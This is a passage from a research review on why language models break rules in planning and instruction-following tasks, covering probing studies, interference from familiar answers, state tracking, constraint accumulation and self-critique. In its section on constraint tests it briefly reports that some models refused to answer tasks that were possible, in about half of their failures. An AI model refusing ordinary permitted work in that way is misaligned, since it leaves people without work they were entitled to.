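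Researchers must change a model's activations and see whether the output changes to find out whether the model uses some information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this with image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

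### Legal and illegal steps in a model trained to plan

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on valid plans for Blocksworld and a simplified Logistics domain, so the training text contained no illegal steps. Some models learned from efficient plans found by a classical planner. Others learned from random walks, which are sequences of randomly chosen legal actions, with the final state treated as the goal. A third group learned from random walks that never returned to an earlier state.

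The researchers cut off one of the model's own valid plans at a random point and added each possible next action in turn, legal or illegal. They recorded the activations for the added action and the probability the model gave it.

Linear probes classified actions as legal or illegal almost perfectly from the middle layers onwards, with an F1 score of about 1.0, whatever the training data. F1 combines the share of actions the probe labeled legal that were legal with the share of legal actions it found. Accuracy would have been misleading because often more than 90% of the possible actions were illegal, so a probe could score well by calling everything illegal.

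The model's own probabilities separated legal from illegal actions much less reliably. The table shows how often the model gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one.

| Training plans | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 36% | 33% |
| Efficient plans from a planner | 9% | 4% |

The models in the bottom row wrote valid plans for 99% to 100% of the test problems of the size they had trained on, so their result in the table doesn't show that they ignore rules they have learned. They gave nearly all the probability to one good action and almost none to any other, legal or illegal. Random walks contain many different legal actions in similar situations, so models trained on them spread their probability over more of the legal actions. In both cases the probabilities reflect what usually came next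 in training, which can differ from what the rules allow.

The models were less reliable on larger problems. Those trained on efficient plans wrote valid plans for 64% of problems with six blocks and 10% of those with ten. The probes still separated legal from illegal actions well. This seems to support the idea that the models represented the rules but something else had more influence on the actions they wrote.

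Emami and colleagues analyzed only valid plans, so they did not examine any step where the model broke a rule. The probes also read activations for an action that was already in the model's input. A model might represent that a step is illegal only after the step is written, when it is too late to avoid it. The researchers did not change the activations, and they say it is unclear whether the information they found plays any part in planning.

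Facts about the state were harder to decode than legality. Probes perfectly identified whether the hand was empty, but did poorly at identifying which block was on which. Emami and colleagues suggest this may be partly due to the balance of true and false examples in the probes' training data.

OthelloGPT, a much smaller model trained only on 20 million games of random legal moves in the board game Othello, shows that rule-breaking doesn't require natural language. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the model gave to illegal moves rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves, and also distinguish between moves onto an occupied square, moves that captured nothing and moves made out of turn. The researchers left it to future work to test whether this information influences the model's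 choice of moves by changing the activations.

### Checking a step and surveying the possibilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied general-purpose models that had no extra training in planning. It used ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions of eight kinds from 13 planning domains. Some questions require only local rule checking, such as working out what an action changes or finding where a given plan first breaks a rule. Others require considering everything that could happen, such as finding an action that can never become legal.

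The 11 models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families and had up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers analyzed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers people's abilities from which questions they get right. The version they preferred has two abilities:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the difficulty of the question for each. Because the formula multiplies, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the two factors are 0.9 and 0.1, the chance of a correct answer is only 9%.

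Huang and colleagues interpret θ₁ as the ability to check rules locally and θ₂ as the ability to enumerate reachable states. Local checking improved strongly with model size (regression coefficient +4.34), but enumeration barely improved (+0.07). Step-by-step reasoning raised local checking by 1.81 and lowered enumeration by 0.39. The researchers acknowledge that the way the benchmark divides its questions may have contributed to this split. The hardest enumeration questions were also so difficult that small improvements would not show.

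An illegal step is mainly a failure of local checking, so these results fit the large drop in violations that came with reasoning models. Weak enumeration is more likely to produce plans that obey the rules but reach a dead end, as o1-preview's did in Floortile.

Qwen3.5-27B then received a computed list of the facts or actions reachable in each problem, but not the answer. The table shows its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning.

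| Question | No list | Complete list |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first illegal step in a plan | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| State what an action changes | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| List every legal action | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Identify which facts can become true | 56.9% | 70.0% |
| Find a fact that every successful plan must make true | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Find an action that can never become legal | 6.9% | 10.0% |

The list helped substantially only with the question about which facts can become true. On that question, a partial list cut accuracy to 36.9% and a falsified list also lowered it, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the model was evidently using the list's contents. The model did much worse when it had to write a program to produce the list itself, scoring 35.4%, mostly because its programs described the problem incorrectly.

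Qwen3.5-27B was also far better at finding an illegal step in a finished plan than at listing the legal actions in a situation. The comparison isn't exact, because a planner needs only one legal action at a time. But the result fits the possibility that models recognise an illegal step more easily once it is written down.

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues showed Qwen models candidate answers and asked whether each was valid. Linear probes on the models' activations were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgments. The probe was right and the model wrong in 32% of cases, and both were wrong in 18%. The gap was most striking for questions about what an action changes, where the probe was right 88% of the time, including 45% of cases where the model was wrong.

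The activations contained more information about validity than the answers expressed, but we can't conclude that all of the 32% were failures to express information that the model holds, as the researchers describe them. If the probe's judgments and the model's were independent, the probe would still be right and the model wrong in about 0.66 × 0.50 = 33% of cases. The figures also imply that the model was right and the probe wrong in about 16% of cases.

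The supplied lists corrected 14.3% of the cases in which both the probe and the model had been wrong and 12.2% of those in which only the model had been wrong, a difference well within chance. If the probe results had identified two different kinds of failure, the lists should have helped more with one than with the other, so this is another reason to interpret the probe results cautiously.

### When a more common answer wins

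Tasks simpler than planning give the clearest evidence that a model can have the right answer and still write a wrong one. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. The model correctly listed all seven letters of "infidel", then answered "infield".

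The researchers tested the same model on counting letters, decoding such ciphers and forming acronyms. It favoured common answers in each task. They then either instructed the model not to rely on prior knowledge or trained a single one of its layers on a few thousand examples.

| Version | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
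| After training one layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The instruction contains no information about the answers, so the gains in counting and acronyms suggest that the model already had much of the ability these tasks require. The gains from extra training are harder to interpret because the training might have taught the model the tasks. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues tested the model only on problems whose answers had not appeared in the training examples. The same kind of training also produced smaller gains in multiplication and in writing out a given number of letters, where the model has no common answer to give in place of the right one.

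Here, the accuracy of linear probes fell to nearly zero on answers that were not in the probes' training data, although the model could produce many of those answers after a one-line instruction. A researcher who relied on probes alone might have concluded that the model had never worked them out.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this competition when a prompt gives a word a new meaning. The design follows the Stroop test, in which people have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor" under that definition. The right answer is "forest", but the usual meaning favours "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a bland word such as "class". For each prompt, the score is

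S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

and the interference is the control prompt's score minus the "doctor" prompt's score. For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the scores were about 16.8 and 8.0, so the interference was 8.8. The model still considered "forest" about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital" in the "doctor" prompt. The old meaning weakened the new definition without overturning it, much as the need to bring the car only shifted models' preference for walking to the car wash.

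Average interference was positive in all 11 open models tested. It was larger when the model ordinarily had a stronger preference for the familiar answer, as a natural-language prior would predict, except for words redefined as their opposites, where the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Wang also changed the activations in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Copying activations from the control prompt into the conflicting one, at the redefined word, its new meaning and the later question, restored nearly all of the lost preference for the right answer. In all 142 cases, the repair worked less well if the activation for the new meaning came from a different example, and in each of the five models the average result was then worse than with no repair. This mismatched activation made the familiar answer less probable, but it reduced the probability of the right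 answer more. Weakening the old association is therefore not enough if the model doesn't also retain the new rule. The experiment used only words redefined as their opposites, so it doesn't explain why stronger priors cause more interference elsewhere.

### A wrong picture of the state

The state barely changes in these word tasks, but it changes at every step of a plan. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested whether agents lose track of the state before they break a rule. Their agents moved objects, navigated rooms with locked doors or used software tools in sequence. After each action, the model updated a written record of the state, and Song and Cai compared this record with the true state. They counted the record as failed when its average accuracy over several steps dropped below half.

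When Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini failed on runs near the limit of what they could handle, the record failed before the first illegal action 71% to 78% of the time, typically two steps earlier. In most of the other runs, both happened at the same step, and the illegal action came first in at most 3%. The records' average accuracy fell from 79–88% three steps before the illegal action to 37–46% by the time of the action.

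This is good evidence that losing track often leads to illegal steps, at least when there is a lot to track. But it comes from the written record, and the model's activations might have represented the state more accurately. The order of events also doesn't prove that the faulty record caused the illegal action. A more direct test would check whether each illegal action would have been legal in the state the agent had recorded.

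A model that is able to track the state can still fail by writing the wrong next step. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a model, trained to predict how programs run, on long series of swaps. Its accuracy fell sharply as the series grew longer, and most errors began when it wrote the wrong next command. When the researchers supplied the correct commands, it tracked the state reliably, helped by writing out the full state at each step.

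### Weighing the three accounts

The evidence that models represent the rules is strongest for basic preconditions. After Gemma 2 9B was trained only on legal steps, its activations separated legal steps from illegal ones. But it was trained on tens of thousands of plans in a single domain, and a small model given a new rule only in its prompt may represent that rule poorly or not at all.

The direct evidence that models can favor a likely answer over the correct one comes from tasks with ciphers, acronyms and redefined words. The evidence that models lose track of the facts comes from tasks much closer to planning, so losing track is the better-supported explanation for illegal steps in long plans. In short problems with few facts to remember, the preference for plausible steps may matter more.

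The two causes could also work together. If a model only weakly represents that C is on A, a weaker competing influence is enough to make it write "pick up A". To tell the causes apart, researchers would need to record a model's activations just before it writes illegal steps that it generated itself. They could then strengthen the information that C is on A and see whether the illegal step disappears. None of the planning studies here did this.

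The planning probes also leave out the strongest models. They covered open models with at most 27 billion parameters, because probing requires access to a model's activations, which the developers of the leading commercial models don't release. GPT-6.1 Sol's few violations on the Bangla problems were errors in amounts of time and money, and may have a different cause from a small model's attempt to lift a covered block.

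## Why do violations grow with the number of rules?

The second claim in Wang and colleagues' explanation is that violations become more common as the number of rules grows. This could be true even if no rule became harder to follow, because more rules give a plan more chances to break one. A closer look at the data is needed to tell whether models also get worse at following each rule when they have more of them to follow.

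### More checks, more chances to fail

Suppose a plan has L steps and each step must satisfy k conditions. Suppose also that the model satisfies each condition with probability q, independently of the others. The plan then contains kL checks, and it follows every rule only if all of them succeed:

P(no violation) = q^(kL)

A 20-step plan with four conditions per step has 80 checks. If the model gets each one right with probability q = 0.99, the chance of no violation is 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 45%. With eight conditions per step, there are 160 checks, and the chance falls to 0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 20%. The share of plans with a violation therefore rises from 55% to 80%, although the model's accuracy on each condition is unchanged.

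Doubling the number of steps has the same effect on violations as doubling the number of conditions. If extra rules also make the plans longer, a rise in violations could come from the added rules or the added steps.

In real plans the number of conditions varies from step to step, so the exponent is the total number of conditions across all steps. The valid six-step plan for the three-block problem has 14: three each for unstacking C, picking up B and picking up A, two for each stacking step, and one for putting C down. At q = 0.99, a model would satisfy all of them 87% of the time.

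Only the preconditions of the actions in the plan count towards this total. A domain with 12 actions has more rules than one with four, but if each action has about three preconditions, each step still involves about three checks. This may be why the number of actions seemed to matter little for o1. But a constraint that applies throughout the plan, such as a spending limit, adds a check at many or all steps.

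The growth also depends heavily on how reliable the model is. At q = 0.999, going from 80 checks to 160 lowers the chance of no violation only from 92% to 85%. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic, a simple domain, which suggests that reliability can be very high there. A model would need to get each step right 99.96% of the time to have a 50% chance of completing a plan that long. This figure isn't an estimate of GPT-5's reliability, because the plan was one success among many attempts at different tasks and GPT-5 may have corrected mistakes while reasoning.

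The formula applies whatever makes the model fail a check, so a rise in violations with the number of rules is not evidence that training on natural language causes the errors.

### Up to twelve constraints on one text

The most detailed measurements come from writing tasks, where a program can check many constraints on one answer. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with one to 12 constraints. A prompt might ask for a short essay on renewable energy that never uses a certain letter, has exactly three paragraphs and includes certain words. The test, called Constraint Saturation Evaluation, draws on 36 types of constraint.

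On average, the share of individual constraints that the models satisfied closely followed a simple formula:

share satisfied = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each additional constraint in the prompt cut the share of constraints the models satisfied by about 8% of its previous value. With eight constraints, the models satisfied 40.7% of them but met all eight in only 5.7% of their answers. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, met every constraint in at least half of its answers with up to six constraints, but not with seven. For 12 of the 15 models, that share fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

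Vasileva attributes this collapse to accumulation because failures on different constraints are nearly independent. The average correlation between two constraints' failures was only 0.067, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always fail together.

However, the averages don't fit the assumption that a model satisfies each constraint independently. If it satisfied each of eight constraints independently with probability 0.41, it would satisfy all eight in 0.41⁸ ≈ 0.08% of its answers. The observed figure is 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

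Part of the gap comes from averaging over models that differ in how often they satisfy constraints. If one model satisfies each constraint 80% of the time and another 20%, their average is 50%, and 0.5⁸ is 0.4%. But the first model meets all eight constraints in 17% of its answers and the second almost never does, so their average success rate is about 8%. Vasileva reports each model's share of constraints satisfied when there were eight. Raising each share to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, which is closer to 5.7% but still too low.

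Differences in difficulty between constraints have a similar effect only if easy constraints tend to appear together. Suppose a model satisfies an easy constraint 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. If every prompt contains one of each, the model satisfies both 9% of the time, which is less than the 25% expected from squaring the 50% average. If half the prompts contain two easy constraints and half contain two hard ones, it satisfies both 41% of the time. Some clustering is plausible here because the program that built the prompts rejected about 82% of random eight-constraint combinations as impossible to satisfy.

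The rest of the gap probably comes from failures that affect many constraints at once. The prompt asked models to put the final answer between special tags. When a model left them out, the checking program scored the whole response, and any reasoning in it could break many constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses. Some models also refused to answer, as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro did in about half of their failures on tasks that were possible. If a model fails every constraint on some prompts, its successes are concentrated in the others, so it satisfies all the constraints more often than its average score per constraint suggests.

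Vasileva compares the results with a prediction that assumes the constraints are independent, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of that assumption. The prediction uses each constraint's average over prompts of every size, and it is 26 percentage points too low even for prompts with one constraint, where independence can't matter.

In a further experiment, three models made five attempts at each prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if any attempt met all the constraints. The success rate rose by only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent. The models often failed repeatedly on the same prompts, so many of the failures were not the random slips that the simple formula assumes.

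### Each rule also becomes harder to follow

The share of individual constraints satisfied fell from about 72% to 41%. Accumulation can't explain this drop. If extra constraints only added more chances to fail, the share would have stayed the same. Harder constraints in the longer prompts don't explain it either, because Vasileva found no significant difference in average difficulty between prompts of different sizes.

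The limit on output length explains some of the fall in success. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens, including their reasoning, and a model with more constraints to consider may run out of tokens. With a larger limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept about 88% of its per-constraint success with each added constraint, compared with 73% under the smaller limit.

The fall was also uneven across constraints. Models wrote an exact number of sentences almost every time when that was the only constraint, but only 54% of the time over the whole test. They obeyed a ban on a particular word 98% of the time when it was the only constraint and 90% of the time over the whole test. More generally, performance fell fastest on constraints that require a model to keep count or track something as it writes. Many planning rules are of this kind. For example, a model can tell whether a block is clear only by tracking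 earlier moves.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tests independence better because it reports each model separately. Its benchmark, ManyIFEval, combines 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions, such as using exactly two bullet points or avoiding commas. The tasks stay the same as the number of instructions grows. In the table, the third column is the second column raised to the tenth power.

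| Model | Share of instructions followed when there are ten | Predicted success on all ten | Observed success on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 98% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 43% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 25% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75% | 6% | 2% |

Multiplying each model's success rates on single instructions predicts well how often it follows all of them. The observed figures are often slightly lower than predicted, as expected when some instructions are harder than others. These models are all old now, but the comparison shows how small differences in reliability on single instructions become large differences in how often a model follows all of them. GPT-4o followed 85% of the instructions and o3-mini followed 98%, yet o3-mini was almost four times as likely to follow all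 ten.

This calculation uses each model's success rate on an instruction given alongside nine others, so it doesn't show whether the others made that instruction harder to follow. To test this, Harada and colleagues also multiplied the success rates of instructions given alone. Across six models, this prediction missed the true rate of following all ten instructions by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points when they used rates measured alongside the other instructions. Most of the misses must have been overestimates, because the true rates were too low to allow underestimates of that size. The models therefore got worse at following individual instructions when they were given more of them.

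GPT-4o's success rate fell from 94% with one instruction to 21% with ten. If it had followed each of the 15 kinds of instruction as often as it did when given that kind alone, it would have followed all ten in a typical set about 34% of the time. So most of the fall came from having more chances to fail, and the rest came from following each instruction less reliably.

Harada and colleagues found a larger drop in a coding test with six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines within a 79-character limit 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when the other five were added. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 99% to 20%. The cause may be another rule, which requires every file to include the MIT License notice, a standard legal text with long sentences. A model that writes the notice without breaking up its lines will violate the length limit. GPT-4o did better,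 following all six rules in 68% of its answers.

The choice of checker affects how steep the decline looks. In one comparison, GPT-4o as a judge passed 82% of answers with five instructions and 66% with ten, while the checking program passed 57% and 21%. A study that relied on GPT-4o's verdicts would have concluded that extra instructions did much less harm.

### Rules that don't affect one another

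In both of these tests, all the constraints apply to the same text, so a new constraint can make the task itself harder as well as giving the model more to remember. A word limit, for example, makes it harder to fit in the required words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids this by using rules that can't affect one another. The model receives a meaningless list of common nouns and rules such as "replace every 'lake' with 'stone'". No replacement word appears in the original text or triggers another rule.

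The experiment tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with between one and 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. It recorded more than 640,000 replacements. Kutomanov estimates that the model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly when other demands, such as text length, were as low as possible. When every distinct word in the text had a rule, the estimate fell to 18 or 19.

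Adding rules made GPT-4o mini less accurate here, even though the rules never conflicted. Even if accuracy on each rule stayed the same, an answer that had to apply more rules would be more likely to contain a mistake. If 37 rules each applied once and each replacement had an independent 95% chance of success, only 15% of answers would contain no mistake.

The number of rules alone did not predict difficulty well, though. With eight rules, the model got only about half of the replacements right when the text had eight distinct words, but nearly all of them right when a longer text had 64. Every word had to change in the first text, but only one in eight did in the second. The comparable measure in planning might be how often the rules affect a step, rather than how many rules the prompt lists.

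Accuracy also fell as the answer went on. It hardly changed at first, but then each doubling of a word's position in the answer cut the odds of a correct replacement by a factor of about 14. Part of this drop came from answers that broke down altogether, because Kutomanov counted a replacement as wrong if the program could no longer match the answer to the original text. The result is a warning for planning research because accuracy fell even though the model had no changing state to track, since replacing a word doesn't depend on earlier replacements.

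Models can also overlook rules in a long prompt. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, models had to follow up to six formatting requirements introduced at different points in a conversation. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that models followed by 22 percentage points. In another, models had to include up to 500 specified words in a business report. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them, and most errors on long lists were omissions. Planning prompts usually contain far fewer rules and keep them together, which may be why omitted constraints were a minor cause of failure in PlanningBench.

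### One more sentence in a planning problem

In the closest planning experiment, by Huang and colleagues, adding one sentence of constraint often halved the success rate. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model they tested, the success rate fell by around 30%. The main tests used Blocksworld with 2 to 15 blocks and CoinCollector, in which an agent searches a house of 3 to 11 rooms for a coin.

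Accumulation can't account for a drop that large. The Blocksworld prompt states about eight restrictions. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems under those eight. Adding a ninth that is as easy to follow as the others should lower success to 0.8^(9/8) ≈ 78%. For success to fall to 40%, the model would have to break the new restriction half the time, or the new restriction would have to cause errors elsewhere in the plan.

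Many of the added sentences aren't extra rules. Huang and colleagues illustrate four types with a small problem in which a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is beside them, and the goal is to reverse the stack.

| Type | What the added sentence says | Steps in the resulting plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4 |
| Initial | All three blocks start on the table | 2 |
| Goal | All three blocks should end up on the table | 2 |
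| Action | After moving the red block, move the yellow one immediately | 6 |
| State | No stack may ever be more than one block high | No plan exists |

The first two types replace the starting position or the goal and make the plan shorter. A model that fails on them has probably kept to the original start or goal. Only the last two types restrict which steps are allowed. The action constraint also makes the plan two steps longer, which gives the model more chances to fail. The state constraint leaves the problem with no solution, which happens occasionally in the benchmark. Several models tested elsewhere have been poor at recognising impossible problems.

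The drop may therefore be due less to the extra rule than to the change from a familiar problem. Blocksworld has been a standard test for decades, and models have probably seen many solutions to it. Malek and colleagues showed with their altered puzzles that models can give the familiar answer even after a small change has made it wrong.

However, familiarity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues also replaced all the Blocksworld names with meaningless ones and had models translate the problems into PDDL for a classical planner to solve. Renaming did little harm to the translations without added constraints, but with them, success fell by two-thirds or more. If the constraints hurt only because they conflicted with a familiar problem, removing the familiar names should have reduced the damage. Some models can recognise Blocksworld from its structure, though, so renaming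 may not have removed all the familiarity.

The translation results also show that losing track of the blocks during a long plan can't be the only cause. Constraints sharply lowered success in this setting too, even though the classical planner tracks the state perfectly. Some of the failures must have come from the model misunderstanding the added constraint or translating it incorrectly.

### Longer plans and more objects

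Wang and colleagues had already found that success in Blocksworld fell as the number of blocks grew. When Huang and colleagues tested problems with 50 blocks, success fell sharply for every model except Gemini 3 Flash, even without added constraints.

Longer plans require more checks, and having more facts to track may make the model less likely to succeed at each one. These effects are hard to separate in Blocksworld because plan length and the number of facts both grow with the number of blocks.

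An experiment by Wang and Sun, which Kutomanov also reviews, tests the effect of the number of facts alone. A model read a stream of changing values for several named items and had to report the latest value of each. With input length held constant, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two items to below 5% with 46. The instruction never changed, so the number of rules did not cause the decline.

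### An experiment to separate the causes

There are three main explanations. The first is accumulation, in which each rule is as easy to check as before, but more rules mean more chances to break one. The second is interference, in which a new rule makes the model worse at following the old ones, either because the model has to divide its attention among more rules or because fewer valid plans remain. The third is loss of state, in which the model loses track of more facts as the plan grows longer or involves more objects.

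Researchers could separate them by adding rules to a planning problem without changing the blocks, the goal or the best plan. In the three-block problem, they could forbid stacking C on B, or A on C. Neither rule affects the valid six-step plan. They could then measure how often models break the original preconditions, for example by picking up A while C is on top of it.

A validator would have to count these errors step by step. Because an illegal action has no next state, the fair measure at each step is the share of plans still legal up to that point that then break an original precondition. The explanations predict different results:

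| Change to the problem | Accumulation | Interference | Loss of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add rules that leave the best plan legal | No change in errors per original check | More errors per original check | No change |
| Lengthen the plan under the same rules | No change in errors per check | No change | More errors in later steps |
| Give the model the correct state before each step | No change | No change | Fewer errors |

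The first test needs a control that adds the same number of irrelevant sentences to the prompt, because a longer prompt might cause errors by itself. The third test is needed because the word-replacement results show that accuracy can fall later in an answer even when there is no state to track. If errors in later steps persist when the model has the correct state, something other than losing track of it must be causing them.

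A further version could add a rule that blocks the usual plan but allows another plan of the same length. If simply adding one more rule causes the large drop that Huang and colleagues found, success should fall whether or not the rule blocks the usual plan. If the drop comes from having to abandon a familiar solution, success should fall mainly when the rule blocks the usual plan.

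## Can a model catch its violations by reasoning in words?

A model that could reliably spot its own illegal steps would hardly need the outside checks that Wang and colleagues call for. In 2024, GPT-4 often failed to spot them even on small problems. Models have since improved a great deal, partly through better instructions for checking and partly because developers now train them to reason at length.

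### Why checking might be easier, and why it might fail

A model can check a plan in words by restating the rules before it plans, writing out the facts that hold after each step, or criticising and revising a finished draft. A second model can also judge the draft. In the three-block problem, writing out the state would put "C is on A" directly before the point where the model might write "pick up A", instead of several lines earlier.

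Checking a plan takes less work than finding one. If four actions are legal at each of six steps, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, but checking one means comparing preconditions with the state only six times. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that this helps language models. They argue that if a model answers mainly by retrieving and adapting similar text, the amount of computation a task requires in principle hardly matters. Later evidence is more favourable to checking. For instance, Qwen3.5-27B was much better at finding an illegal step in a finished plan than at listing the legal actions.

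More seriously, the checker may share the planner's errors. A model that treats lifting a block with another on top as a valid "pick up" may plan that step and then approve it. It would then miss more errors in its own plans than in plans with randomly inserted mistakes. Using a second model as the checker avoids this only if its errors differ from the planner's.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 answer a problem and then, in a separate request, check the answer. If GPT-4 found a fault, its criticism and all the earlier attempts went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In a comparison condition, a conventional program checked the answers instead, without error.

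The experiments used 100 problems from each of four tasks: the two versions of Blocksworld; Game of 24, in which the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24; and graph colouring, in which linked points need different colours. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test of GPT-4's verdicts on at least 500 answers per task.

| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-critique | Solved with the perfect checker | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
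|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 7% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 19% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97% |

Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost every right answer and often ended with a wrong one. Its verdicts on Mystery Blocksworld were 79.6% accurate, but rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%, because 397 of the 500 plans were invalid. GPT-4's written criticisms of plans also often misjudged whether an action's preconditions held.

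A simple formula shows how much a critic like this can help. Let v be the share of drafts that are valid, r the share of valid drafts that the critic rejects, and a the share of invalid drafts that it accepts. Then

share of accepted plans that are valid = v(1 − r) / [v(1 − r) + (1 − v)a]

With GPT-4's Blocksworld figures (v = 0.40, r = 0.15, a = 0.19), about 75% of accepted plans should be valid, but the actual loop solved only 55% of the problems. The formula assumes that every problem is equally hard, but GPT-4 failed repeatedly on some of them. When it made 15 fresh attempts at each problem and a perfect checker picked out any valid plan, it solved only 68%, although 15 independent attempts with a 40% chance each would almost always include a valid plan. On a problem that the model can't solve, each new draft only gives the critic another chance to accept a bad plan.

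### Writing out the state while planning

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, often by showing it worked examples. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) tested this method on 261 easy Blocksworld problems. Every block started on the table and the goal was a single stack, so a model only had to find the bottom block and build upwards.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
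|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 4% | 19% | 10% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5% | 21% | 10% |
| Examples that give the state and justify each action | 7% | 15% | 5% |
| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51% | 37% | 37% |
| Examples of a method for this type of problem only | 59% | 41% | 25% |

Examples that traced the state barely helped GPT-4, and the other two models did worse with them than with no examples. These examples showed how to justify a step but not how to choose the next one. Examples that gave a method for choosing steps helped much more. The general method was to unstack all the blocks onto the table and then rebuild.

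In Stechly and colleagues' tests, the general method did almost as well as the narrowest prompt for GPT-4 and better for Claude 3 Opus, so their figures don't support their conclusion that only the narrowest prompt brought a large improvement. Their other main finding is better supported. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the gains shrank quickly as the required stacks grew taller, so the models had not learned a procedure that they could apply to stacks of any size.

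### Checking one precondition at a time

Better instructions can make self-critique much more effective. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, told the model to do three things for every action in its draft:

1. Find the action's preconditions in the PDDL domain definition.
2. Verify whether they hold.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

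The model judged each plan only after going through all of it. If it found a fault, it tried again, up to ten times, with its earlier drafts and critiques in the prompt.

On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 50% to 86%. Taking a majority vote among five critiques of each draft plan raised it to 89%, close to the 92% the model reached with a validator's feedback. In Logistics, self-critique raised its success rate from 61% to 93%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also improved by more than 20 points in Blocksworld, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve there.

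Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the instructions in tests on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. About 56% of the first drafts were valid.

| Instructions for the critique | Success after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | 79.5% |
| Without the domain definition | 74.4% |
| Also without the three steps, but still told to verify each action | 64.0% |
| Told only to verify the plan with chain of thought | 57.5% |

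Asking Gemini to check the plan in general terms was almost useless, but it caught many errors when it had to test each precondition and update the state. These detailed checks may partly explain why it did better than GPT-4, but Gemini was also newer and had 16 solved examples to help it plan.

Most of the remaining mistakes were faulty plans that the model accepted. Voting can reduce these if they are random slips. If each critique independently missed a faulty plan 20% of the time, a majority vote of five critiques would miss it about 6% of the time. But voting can't correct a misunderstanding that all five share.

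In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, simpler methods helped non-reasoning models only slightly. A draft-and-revise method limited to names and formatting never beat a direct request by more than five points.

### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models can check their steps before they answer, without a separate critique prompt. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview on 600 Blocksworld problems. It solved 97.8% of them, while the best earlier model solved 62.6%. When random strings replaced the names in the problems, o1-preview solved 37.3%, while earlier models had solved none.

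o1-preview's reasoning was much less reliable on longer problems. It solved only 23.6% of 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps. It also correctly labelled only 27 of 100 impossible problems as impossible, and wrote a full plan for 54 of them. When the names were random strings, it labelled 11.5% of solvable problems as impossible.

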